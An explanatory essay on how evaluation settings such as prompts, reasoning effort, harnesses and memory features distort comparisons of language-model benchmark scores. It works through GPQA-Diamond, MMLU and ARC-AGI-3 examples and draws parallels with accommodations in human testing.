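# How deployment settings distort comparisons of AI model capability, and how to make the comparisons valid

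## What stands behind a capability score

A language model is a program that reads and writes text one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of a word. To compare two models, evaluators usually run both on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each model gets a score, often the percentage of tasks it got right. Developers, buyers and regulators tend to assume that the model with the higher score is more capable.

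But to run a model, someone has to decide what instructions come before the question, how long the model may work, how randomly it picks its words and whose computers it runs on. Each of these is a setting, which is anything an evaluator, company or user can change about how a model runs, other than its weights (the numbers that training produced). The full list of settings behind one score is its configuration, and the value a setting takes when nobody chooses one is its default. A score reflects both the model and its configuration, so if two models ran under different configurations, some of the gap between their scores may come from the settings.

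### From the question to the score

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, each with four options and one correct answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found plenty of room for disagreement about how to run it, even with this simple format.

The evaluator's script first adds text around the question. This text may begin with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a company, developer or evaluator places before the user's message. Next comes the question template, the wording around the question and its options. Epoch AI looked at four public codebases for running GPQA-Diamond (one from the research group EleutherAI, two from OpenAI and one from the chip company Groq) and found that no two match.

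| Codebase | System prompt | Question template | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, lm-evaluation-harness | None | Asks for step-by-step thinking | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI, simple-evals | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | Asks for step-by-step thinking and prescribes the last line | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | None | Asks only for the letter of the final answer | 1.0 |
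| Groq, openbench | "You are a helpful assistant." | Prescribes the last line | 0.5 |

Temperature is one of the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each next token. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe the core of a language model as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a number for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software converts those numbers into probabilities and draws a token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token; at higher temperatures, less likely tokens have a better chance of being drawn. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and call everything else "background conditions", though they admit that the boundary is largely a convention. The definition of settings given above uses the same boundary.

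Other settings affect how much the model writes. Reasoning effort controls how much it thinks before answering, often in levels from none to max. A token limit caps the length of the response, and a response cut off before its final answer letter scores zero. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, needs more than 32,000 tokens to handle GPQA-Diamond properly, but some hosting companies set a lower cap. Many models also have a verbosity setting, a parameter or instruction that makes the visible answer shorter or longer.

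The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. It does very little on a multiple-choice test, but on a task such as repairing a program, it determines which files the model can open and what happens after a failed command. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a harness with memory and retries may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness.

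The request then reaches the model through a consumer app, the developer's programming interface (API), or another company's hosting service. Settings can get lost on the way. In Epoch AI's tests of gpt-oss, Amazon's hosting service did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting from the intermediary OpenRouter, and all three effort levels performed the same.

Finally, the script has to find the answer in the response, usually by matching a text pattern. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which this step made GPT-4 seem to have got worse at a coding task between two versions. The newer version had merely formatted its code differently, and the marking rule did not allow for that.

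### Splitting the score into parts

It helps to write the score of model *m* under setting *s* as a sum:

score(*m*, *s*) = average + model effect(*m*) + setting effect(*s*) + interaction(*m*, *s*) + run-to-run noise

The average covers all the models and settings being compared. The model effect is how far a model scores above or below that average, on average across settings. The setting effect is how much a setting raises or lowers scores, on average across models. An interaction occurs when a setting changes one model's score more than another's, or in the opposite direction. Noise is the variation in scores between repeated runs of the same configuration.

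The sum comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), the theory addresses how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to other conditions the researcher would find equally acceptable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies a longer version of the sum to language models, with separate terms for questions, prompts, temperatures and models. This version treats a change of harness as a change of prompt.

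A well-known announcement supplies numbers to put in. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reported 90.0% for the model Gemini Ultra on MMLU, an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects, against an earlier best of 86.4%, which belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4. The gap was 3.6 percentage points (simply "points" from here on). Gemini Ultra had reached its score by an elaborate procedure. It produced 32 reasoned answers to each question, and if enough of them agreed, the consensus counted; otherwise the script fell back on the single likeliest answer, given without reasoning. GPT-4's 86.4% came from a different procedure. To its credit, Google also ran both models both ways:

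| | Single likeliest answer | 32 reasoned answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 84.0 | 90.0 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 87.3 | +3.1 |
| Gemini Ultra's lead | −0.2 | +2.7 | |

Gemini Ultra averages 87.0 across the two settings and GPT-4 averages 85.75, so their model effects differ by 1.25 points. The 32-answer procedure averages 88.65 across the two models and the single answer averages 84.1, so the setting effects differ by 4.55 points.

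If a chart showed Gemini Ultra with 32 answers beside GPT-4 with one, Gemini Ultra would lead by 5.8 points, 1.25 from the models and 4.55 from the procedure. If the procedures were swapped, GPT-4 would lead by 3.3 points. The procedure is a confounder, a setting that differs between the models compared and also affects the score, so that readers mistake its effect for a difference between models.

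Giving both models the same setting removes the confounder, because the setting effect appears in both scores and drops out when one subtracts them:

gap = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + noise

This is why a setting effect that all models share does no harm in a comparison. Had 32 answers added 4.55 points to each model, Gemini Ultra would have led by 1.25 under either procedure. In fact the procedure added 6.0 points to one and 3.1 to the other, and that difference of 2.9 survives the subtraction. Gemini Ultra is ahead with 32 answers and level, or a hair behind, with one. Both comparisons are properly controlled and they disagree, so "which model is better at MMLU?" has no answer until someone names the setting. (With one score per cell, some of the 2.9 could also be noise. Telling the two apart takes reruns, and a dependable estimate of the interaction takes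 more settings than two.)

### Chance error

Noise behaves quite differently from a confounder, and there is a standard way to size it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different score. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of that chance variation, is

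SE = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of questions. Take a score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Then 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177, dividing by 198 gives 0.00089, and the square root is 0.030, or 3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 71% to 83%. The formula is an approximation, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites work showing that intervals of this kind fail on small benchmarks. With 198 questions it is best to read the 3 points as a rough figure.

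Epoch AI ran gpt-oss at high effort with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The differences between settings were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same. The prompt may still have a small effect, but a benchmark of this size cannot detect it.

Comparing two models increases the uncertainty. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the scores are treated as independent, the gap between them has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A lead then needs to exceed about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends working from the difference on each question instead, since models tend to do badly on the same questions. If the correlation between the two models' question scores is 0.5, this reduces the standard error of the gap to 3 points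 without any more testing.

Adding questions reduces chance error, and using four times as many halves it. Rerunning the same questions helps less, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the error from which questions happened to be chosen. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

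Rerun noise is also not usually the main source of differences in scores. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributed only 1.2% of the variance in question-level results to differences between whole runs when comparing reasoning strategies, and 0.6% when comparing models. Question difficulty and the interactions of system with benchmark and system with question accounted for far more. About a quarter of the variance was unexplained. Some of that is probably randomness on single questions that evens out over a run, so the low percentages don't show that individual answers are repeatable.

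Against a confounder, more questions and more reruns do nothing at all. If one model ran at high effort and the other at low, a thousand repetitions will reproduce the same unfair gap with ever greater precision. Messing makes a related point about the choice of prompt. In simplified form, the variance of a score is

variance = question variance / *N* + prompt variance / *V*

for *N* questions and *V* prompts. Nearly every benchmark has *V* = 1, and the second term then stays put however large *N* becomes. Say that rewording the prompt typically moves a score by 2 points. On 198 questions the true standard error is 3.6 points where the formula for questions alone gives 3.0, which is tolerable. On 20,000 questions the true figure is still 2.0 and the formula gives 0.3. In Messing's simulations the usual 95% intervals accordingly contained the right value less and less often as the number of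 questions grew.

The size of the neglected part depends on the benchmark. Messing found that MMLU scores ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants, and that prompts accounted for under 3% of the variance of the average score. On a safety benchmark graded by other language models, the choice of judges accounted for 44%.

### Capability and performance

People usually want to know about the capability behind a score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. "Latent" means that nobody observes it directly. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark result is therefore an inference about capability, though people often present it as a measurement.

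Cognitive scientists have long separated competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. When researchers showed infants objects that floated without support, the infants stared longer, as if surprised. They had some grasp of falling objects but lacked the motor control to show it. Better conditions do not always reveal a hidden ability, though. Chimpanzees cannot speak, perhaps only because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

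Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, list three kinds of obstacle that can hide a language model's competence. The test may make demands unrelated to the skill in question, the model may have too little computation, for example because of a low limit on thinking tokens, or one process inside the model may interfere with another that would have solved the problem. Evaluators control the first two through the settings. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which people beat language models at tracking grammar through nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback while the models had received none, which confounded the comparison. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

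*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests whether such demands hurt all models equally. The study gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same tasks in a harder and an easier format. In one harder format, the model had to answer a question about which word comes next. In the easier version, the researchers read the word's probability directly from the model. The harder formats generally lowered performance, and lowered it more for small models than for large ones. This dependence on size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the formula, it is an interaction between model and test format. The study is good evidence that such interactions exist, but it used early models without any fine-tuning, so their size may be different in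 current systems.

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test conditions hid it. OpenAI concludes that if performance is still improving as the token budget grows, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. Its example is a set of simulated cyberattacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Developers have an obvious interest in this argument, but these results support it.

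Taken too far, the same reasoning would excuse every failure, and some settings produce success without ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a prompt that tells the model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right but shows nothing about whether the model can add. They therefore define a model as having a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. One can test for an attempt by changing the input. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model following the 57 prompt fails this test because its answer stays 57 when 23 becomes 24.

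By this definition, one failed run cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, because the model might have succeeded under other conditions. The definition also complicates the simplest way to make a comparison fair, which is to run every model under identical settings. Harding and Sharadin object that the same conditions can hold back one model more than another, so a comparison of capabilities should vary the conditions to suit each model. This advice is of little use to a buyer who will run both models with one fixed prompt, because the buyer needs to know how they perform with that prompt.

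## State which comparison is being made

Evaluators can be right either to tailor the settings to each model or to use the same ones for both, because "which model is better?" covers several questions, and each needs its own settings.

| Question | What the evaluator holds equal | What a lead supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which does better under the same conditions? | Tasks, marking, harness, effort and limits | One model does better in that configuration | Whether the order holds elsewhere, and how much either model could do with more help |
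| Which can do more in its best credible setup? | Tasks and marking | One model with its setup achieves more than the other with its own | How much of the lead belongs to the model |
| Which achieves more for the same money, tokens or time? | The budget | One is better value at that budget | The order at a larger or smaller budget |
| Which product works better as shipped? | Tasks and marking, with each product on its defaults | A customer would get better results from one product at the time of the test | Why it does better, and whether the other would catch up with different settings |

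OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators has names for two of these. A controlled comparison tests systems under the same conditions. Strong elicitation aims for a model's strongest credible performance, with any harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. Success under strong elicitation is good evidence that a model can do the task in at least one realistic setup. A lead over another model is harder to interpret, since one team may have built a better harness. OpenAI asks evaluators to label such results as comparisons between systems.

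For a controlled comparison, the playbook calls for the same tasks, scoring and budget, and either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses. Evaluators should choose the harnesses in advance, because someone who has already seen the scores could choose one that favours a particular model. OpenAI's example of good practice is METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR runs each batch of models on the same tasks with a few reusable harnesses. When it added tasks and moved to new testing software, it reran the models.

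A shared harness may lack something that one of the models depends on. OpenAI also suggests Codex CLI, its open-source program for running coding agents, as a shared harness. Anyone can inspect the code, but OpenAI develops Codex CLI alongside its own models, so it may still suit them better than it suits other models.

An equal-budget comparison depends on whether the budget is measured in tokens or money. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives an example from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs two and a half times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 75% more per task at maximum effort, so it must use roughly 30% fewer tokens per task. A cap on tokens would therefore favour Astra, whereas a cap on spending would favour Sol.

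When a user can make repeated attempts, the useful figure is the expected cost of one success, which OpenAI includes in its list of what evaluators should report:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose one model succeeds 10% of the time at $2 per attempt and another succeeds 90% of the time at $30. A success costs $20 on average with the weak model and about $33 with the strong one. The weak model is better value if the user can easily recognise a correct result, for example by running a program's tests. If someone has to check every attempt by hand, paying them to check the nine failures expected before each success may cost more than the model does.

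Artificial Analysis also publishes something close to a product comparison, an index of coding agents. According to TNW, Astra scored 67 on the index when running in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. It tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and came in behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which scored 70. A firm choosing a coding tool can use this result directly, but a researcher can't tell from it how much of each score is due to the model.

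### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how it works. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, picks one of a few actions and sees the grid that results. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels count for more. For each level that a model completes,

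level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions a typical human player needed and *a* is the number the model took. A cap limits the credit for beating people, and an unfinished level scores zero. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets 25%. A score of 63% could therefore come from a model that finishes every level with about a quarter more actions than people need, or from one that matches people on some games and fails at others.

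Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation holds back another 55, the semi-private set, for testing commercial models through their APIs.

### The case for a neutral interface

At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short system prompt and no tools, and the best score was 0.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* defends this bare interface by arguing that general intelligence means coping with problems nobody has prepared the system for. If people who know the games write the harness, the model's score partly reflects their insight.

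The foundation had evidence for this. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, a harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. That score shows as little about a model's ability as the prompt that orders it to answer 57. A bare interface also suits the comparison with people, who had played the games with no preparation or external tools.

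But the same wording affected models differently. The launch prompt mentioned that the model's "entire reply will be carried to the next turn". Some models wrote out their thinking in the reply, where they could read it later. GPT and Gemini models returned only an action, according to ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026). ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite notes explicitly, but did not retest the six models it had already scored, which would have cost about $40,000. A comparison between scores from before and after the change is therefore not controlled.

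### Retained reasoning and compaction

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026. This puzzled OpenAI, since Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames the way the official harness handled the model's memory. Each turn worked like this:

1. The harness sent the model the current grid and a record of earlier moves and replies.
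2. The model thought privately, then wrote a reply containing an action and perhaps a brief note.
3. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply, but discarded the private thinking.
4. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

Sol had access to its past moves but not to the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move. Eventually it lost the early moves too. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 grids. Some attempts run far longer than that, and in the June tests ARC Prize saw Claude Opus 4.8 make about 490 moves on a single level.

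OpenAI changed step 3 to use retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation so that the model can draw on it in later turns. In OpenAI's newer API, the harness switches this on by sending the ID of the previous response with each request. OpenAI also replaced step 4 with compaction. When the conversation gets too long, the system summarises it, and the model continues from the summary. The full record is lost, but the summary can preserve what the model learned in the early moves.

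With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI observed that Sol spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. The 25-point gain is for both settings combined, so it does not show how much each contributed.

This is good evidence that the official harness held Sol back, but OpenAI tested only its own model and gave no rival the same change. The experiment therefore can't show that Sol is better than anyone else's model. The news site The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's 38.3% against the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored in the official harness. Besides the different harnesses, Sol's figure came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. In the official harness Sol had scored 13.3% on the public set and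 7.8% on the semi-private set, so the public games were probably easier. (The foundation's paper agrees, although ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as the harder ones.)

Rival models could also score much higher with a different harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests the program against what happens. It reached about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with Sol. These scores can't be used to rank the models, because the team reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or more effort and kept the better result. The harness was also designed by people for this benchmark, and the foundation wants to keep such harnesses out of its official scores.

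### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation ran it on the semi-private games with two harnesses, which *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer supplies, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

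| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

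Reasoning effort changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by 3 in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who tested only one harness would have misjudged the effect of effort in the other. OpenAI's account of Sol suggests a reason. If the harness discards the model's private thinking after every move, the model has to reconstruct the game each time, and more effort helps it do so. If the harness keeps that thinking, the model needs less new thinking per move.

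However, some of the contrast may come from the benchmark. All six Provider Adapter scores are close to 100%, so extra effort could raise them only slightly. On harder games, effort might matter in both harnesses.

Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private thinking does more of its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. That is only a guess, and ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would change on a rerun.

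In this case the best setup was also the best value. The most expensive Provider Adapter run cost less than the cheapest Standard run. ARC Prize also found that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. Within the Standard harness, maximum effort gave the highest score at the lowest cost, so an evaluator who chose a lower effort to save money would have spent more.

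### Which of Astra's scores belongs beside Sol's

The most widely shared comparison was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92.1 points. TNW also published it, and later explained that the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra's harness retained reasoning and used compaction, and Sol's did neither. Astra was also run at high effort and Sol at max.

The better comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, where both scores come from the Standard harness, the semi-private games and maximum effort. Astra still has a very large lead, at 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points, or 40%, of the gap in the popular comparison are the difference between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses.

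A fair comparison with the Provider Adapter would need a Sol score from the same harness and the same games. OpenAI's experiment is only a rough guide because it used the public games. If the two settings also tripled Sol's score on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 22%, still far behind Astra. That figure is an estimate and can't be quoted as a result.

The foundation's Standard harness scores for Sol in July and Astra in September are probably comparable, because two changes that could have spoiled the comparison both came before Sol's run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates a change in scoring to 14 April, when the foundation began comparing models with the median human player instead of the second best. The new system prompt followed on 1 June. The harness may have changed in other ways between the two runs, since ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*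 describes the software as still in beta and the Astra announcement gives no version number for the harness. Someone who needed certainty could check the history of the public code.

A larger doubt is whether both models had the same budget. The foundation's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, and all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that. If Sol's run had to stop at the cap, some of Astra's lead came from a bigger budget, and Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8% were achieved in the same harness but not at equal cost.

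### The case for production settings

OpenAI recommends comparing models with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, because it trains its models with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that removes them tests the model in a setup that OpenAI's main products don't use. This is a strong argument for anyone who will use the model through those products or build on the same API features. OpenAI also has an interest in making it, because these settings raise its models' scores.

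The foundation's objection to harnesses built for its games does not really apply here, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of ARC-AGI-3. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, accepted this point. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if every API user can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

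Part of the dispute was whether the official harness was neutral. The Decoder describes an unresolved complaint that the foundation had tested Sol through an older type of API, without features that Anthropic's API already offered. If so, the common interface gave the two companies' models unequal support. Exam administrators face a similar problem when they decide which candidates may have extra time or other accommodations.

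Production settings also make it hard to compare models on equal terms, because each company designs its own memory features. A lead in the Provider Adapter therefore reflects both the model and those features. Outsiders can't fully inspect the features, since the retained reasoning is hidden even from the foundation. The Standard harness makes the model rely on notes that anyone can read. It is better for testing how models cope with the same limited memory, while the Provider Adapter is better for estimating the results a developer would get using the company's features.

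ARC Prize decided to publish both results from then on, each with a label. It still thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness.

Later results show why the label is necessary. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology news site Paktechstan, gives both scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's own list, *Results*, has a much higher score for Fable 5.2, presumably from the Provider Adapter.

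| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumed) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness but trails it by 2.3 with the Provider Adapter. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because 2.3 points is little more than one of the 55 games and each score comes from a single run. All three models score so close to 100% with the Provider Adapter that those scores are of little use for ranking them. The Standard harness still separates them clearly, but only on how well they play with limited memory.

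On 20 November 2026, the *Results* list gave one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and did not name the harness. It showed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column.

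## Decide which differences in test conditions are fair

Exam boards regularly face the question that divided OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation. When a candidate asks for extra time or a calculator, the board has to decide whether the aid would let the candidate show the ability being tested or would supply part of it. Researchers have studied such decisions for decades, and much of their reasoning applies to AI settings.

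### Standard conditions and exceptions to them

In a standardised test, everyone gets the same questions, instructions, time limit and marking rules, so these conditions can't explain a difference between two scores. Comparisons over time need the same consistency. *Rethinking "Standardization" for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025) quotes "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure" as an adage behind NAEP, the national survey of what American pupils know.

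Identical conditions don't always give people an equal chance, though. A blind candidate given the same printed maths paper as everyone else can't show how much maths they know. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the main American rulebook, allows exceptions on the grounds that changing the procedure for some candidates can make scores more comparable. It is published jointly by the professional bodies for educational researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and specialists in educational measurement (NCME).

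Before granting an exception, a board needs to decide what the test measures, which psychologists call the construct. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) separates the target skills that a test is meant to measure from the access skills that a candidate needs to show them. In a written maths exam, algebra is a target skill, and seeing the page and understanding English are access skills.

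An accommodation removes an obstacle to access without changing what the test measures, so the score still means the same as everyone else's. If an aid changes what the test measures, it is a modification, and the score may no longer be comparable. The same aid can be either, depending on the test. *Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), a review for England's exam regulator Ofqual, points out that a calculator would be the wrong aid in an exam on doing calculations. It might be harmless in a physics exam. Reading the questions aloud removes an obstacle from a maths test, but on a reading test it does some of the reading for the test-taker. *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests* concludes that extra time may be appropriate on those tests and that reading aloud probably changes what they measure.

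### Who benefits from extra time

People can disagree about what a test measures, so researchers have also looked for evidence in the scores. According to the interaction hypothesis, a fair accommodation raises the scores of candidates who face the obstacle and does nothing for the rest. A weaker version lets everyone gain, as long as the candidates with the obstacle gain more. The difference is the differential boost:

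differential boost = gain of candidates with the obstacle − gain of candidates without it

This is an interaction in the sense of the formula for a model's score, with groups of people in place of models.

Researchers have studied extra time more than any other aid. In a 1991 experiment, Runyan gave a reading test to 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without. She recorded their scores after the standard 20 minutes and again when they had finished. As the strict hypothesis predicts, only the students with learning disabilities improved significantly. With the extra time, they did about as well as the others had in 20 minutes. But Zuriff, who reviewed the experiment in 2000, pointed out that anyone who had finished within 20 minutes had no way to improve, so the design limited how much the faster readers could gain.

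Larger reviews give less clear-cut results. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, by Sireci, Li and Scarpati, reports a meta-analysis by Chiu and Pearson (1999) that pooled 20 studies. Tindal reports later meta-analyses, including Gregg and Nelson (2012) on extra time and Buzick and Stone (2014) on reading aloud. The gains below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

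| Aid | Review | Gain with disabilities | Gain without | Differential boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | Chiu and Pearson | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Extra time | Chiu and Pearson | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Extra time | Gregg and Nelson | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Reading maths tests aloud | Buzick and Stone | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The strict hypothesis fails for extra time, because students without disabilities also gain a good deal. The weaker version fits the evidence better, although the boost may be small. Sireci and colleagues proposed adopting it after reviewing about 40 studies, in which both groups usually gained but students with disabilities usually gained more. They suggest that if everybody gains, the standard time limit may be too tight for everybody.

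A comparison without a proper control group can make the boost look bigger than it is. Students with learning disabilities who first sat the SAT, the American college admissions test, in standard time gained 38 points in maths and 45 in the verbal section when they retook it with extra time. Students without disabilities gained about 12 and 13 points from retaking it in standard time, so the extra time accounts for perhaps 26 and 32 points of the first group's gains. Another study estimated that 50% more time would give students without disabilities about 20 points in maths and 10 in the verbal section. On these figures, the differential boost is only about 6 points in maths but 22 in the verbal section, where slow reading presumably lowers scores most. The calculation is rough because it combines different groups of students and assumes that practice helps them all equally.

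Who benefits from extra time also depends heavily on how tight the time limit is. In a few of the 37 studies that Cuff and colleagues reviewed, nobody benefited, apparently because the standard time was already generous. In others, the limit was so tight that hardly anyone could finish even with extra time, and students without disabilities gained more. Extra time also can't help someone who doesn't know the material. A small or negative boost is therefore weak evidence that the obstacle wasn't real.

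A large boost is also weak evidence of fairness. Reading the test aloud raised the reading scores of students with disabilities by 0.56 standard deviations, more than it raised other students' scores, but it probably changes what a reading test measures. Handing out the answers would also raise the weakest students' scores the most. The boost is informative only after the evaluator has decided what the test should measure and ruled out a ceiling on the scores.

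Another check is whether the scores still predict what they should. Sireci and colleagues describe a 2002 study of SAT scores and first-year college grades. Scores earned with extra time predicted grades less accurately, and for students with learning disabilities they tended to predict grades that were too high. Some of those students may have received more time than they needed to make up for their disability. However, the researchers couldn't match the courses taken by students with and without extra time, and the error shrank a lot when they also used school grades to make the predictions.

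### Paper and computer tests

Sometimes a testing programme changes the conditions for everyone, as many did when they moved from paper to computers. A difference in scores caused by how people take a test is called a mode effect. Mead and Drasgow (1993) pooled 159 correlations between paper and computer versions of ability tests taken by adults. After they corrected for measurement error, the correlation was 0.97 for timed tests that depended mainly on solving hard questions. For speeded tests, where the questions are easy and the score depends on how many a person gets through, it was 0.72. One explanation is that filling in a bubble on paper and pressing a key take different movements, which matters when the score depends on speed.

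A correlation of 0.97 means that the two versions rank people in nearly the same order. The scores can still differ, because the correlation wouldn't change if everyone scored 20 points lower on the computer. That drop would distort any comparison between someone who used a computer and someone who didn't.

PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' school skills, ran into this problem in 2015. According to FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison* (2018), 58 countries switched from paper to computers that year, while 14 stayed with paper. The OECD, which runs PISA, had tested the switch beforehand by randomly assigning pupils to answer the same questions on paper or on a computer. John Jerrim and colleagues later analysed the data from three of the countries. Save Our Schools' *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results* reports that, averaged across reading,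 maths and science, pupils on computers scored 22 points lower in Germany, 15 in Ireland and 11 in Sweden. The German gap amounts to more than six months of schooling.

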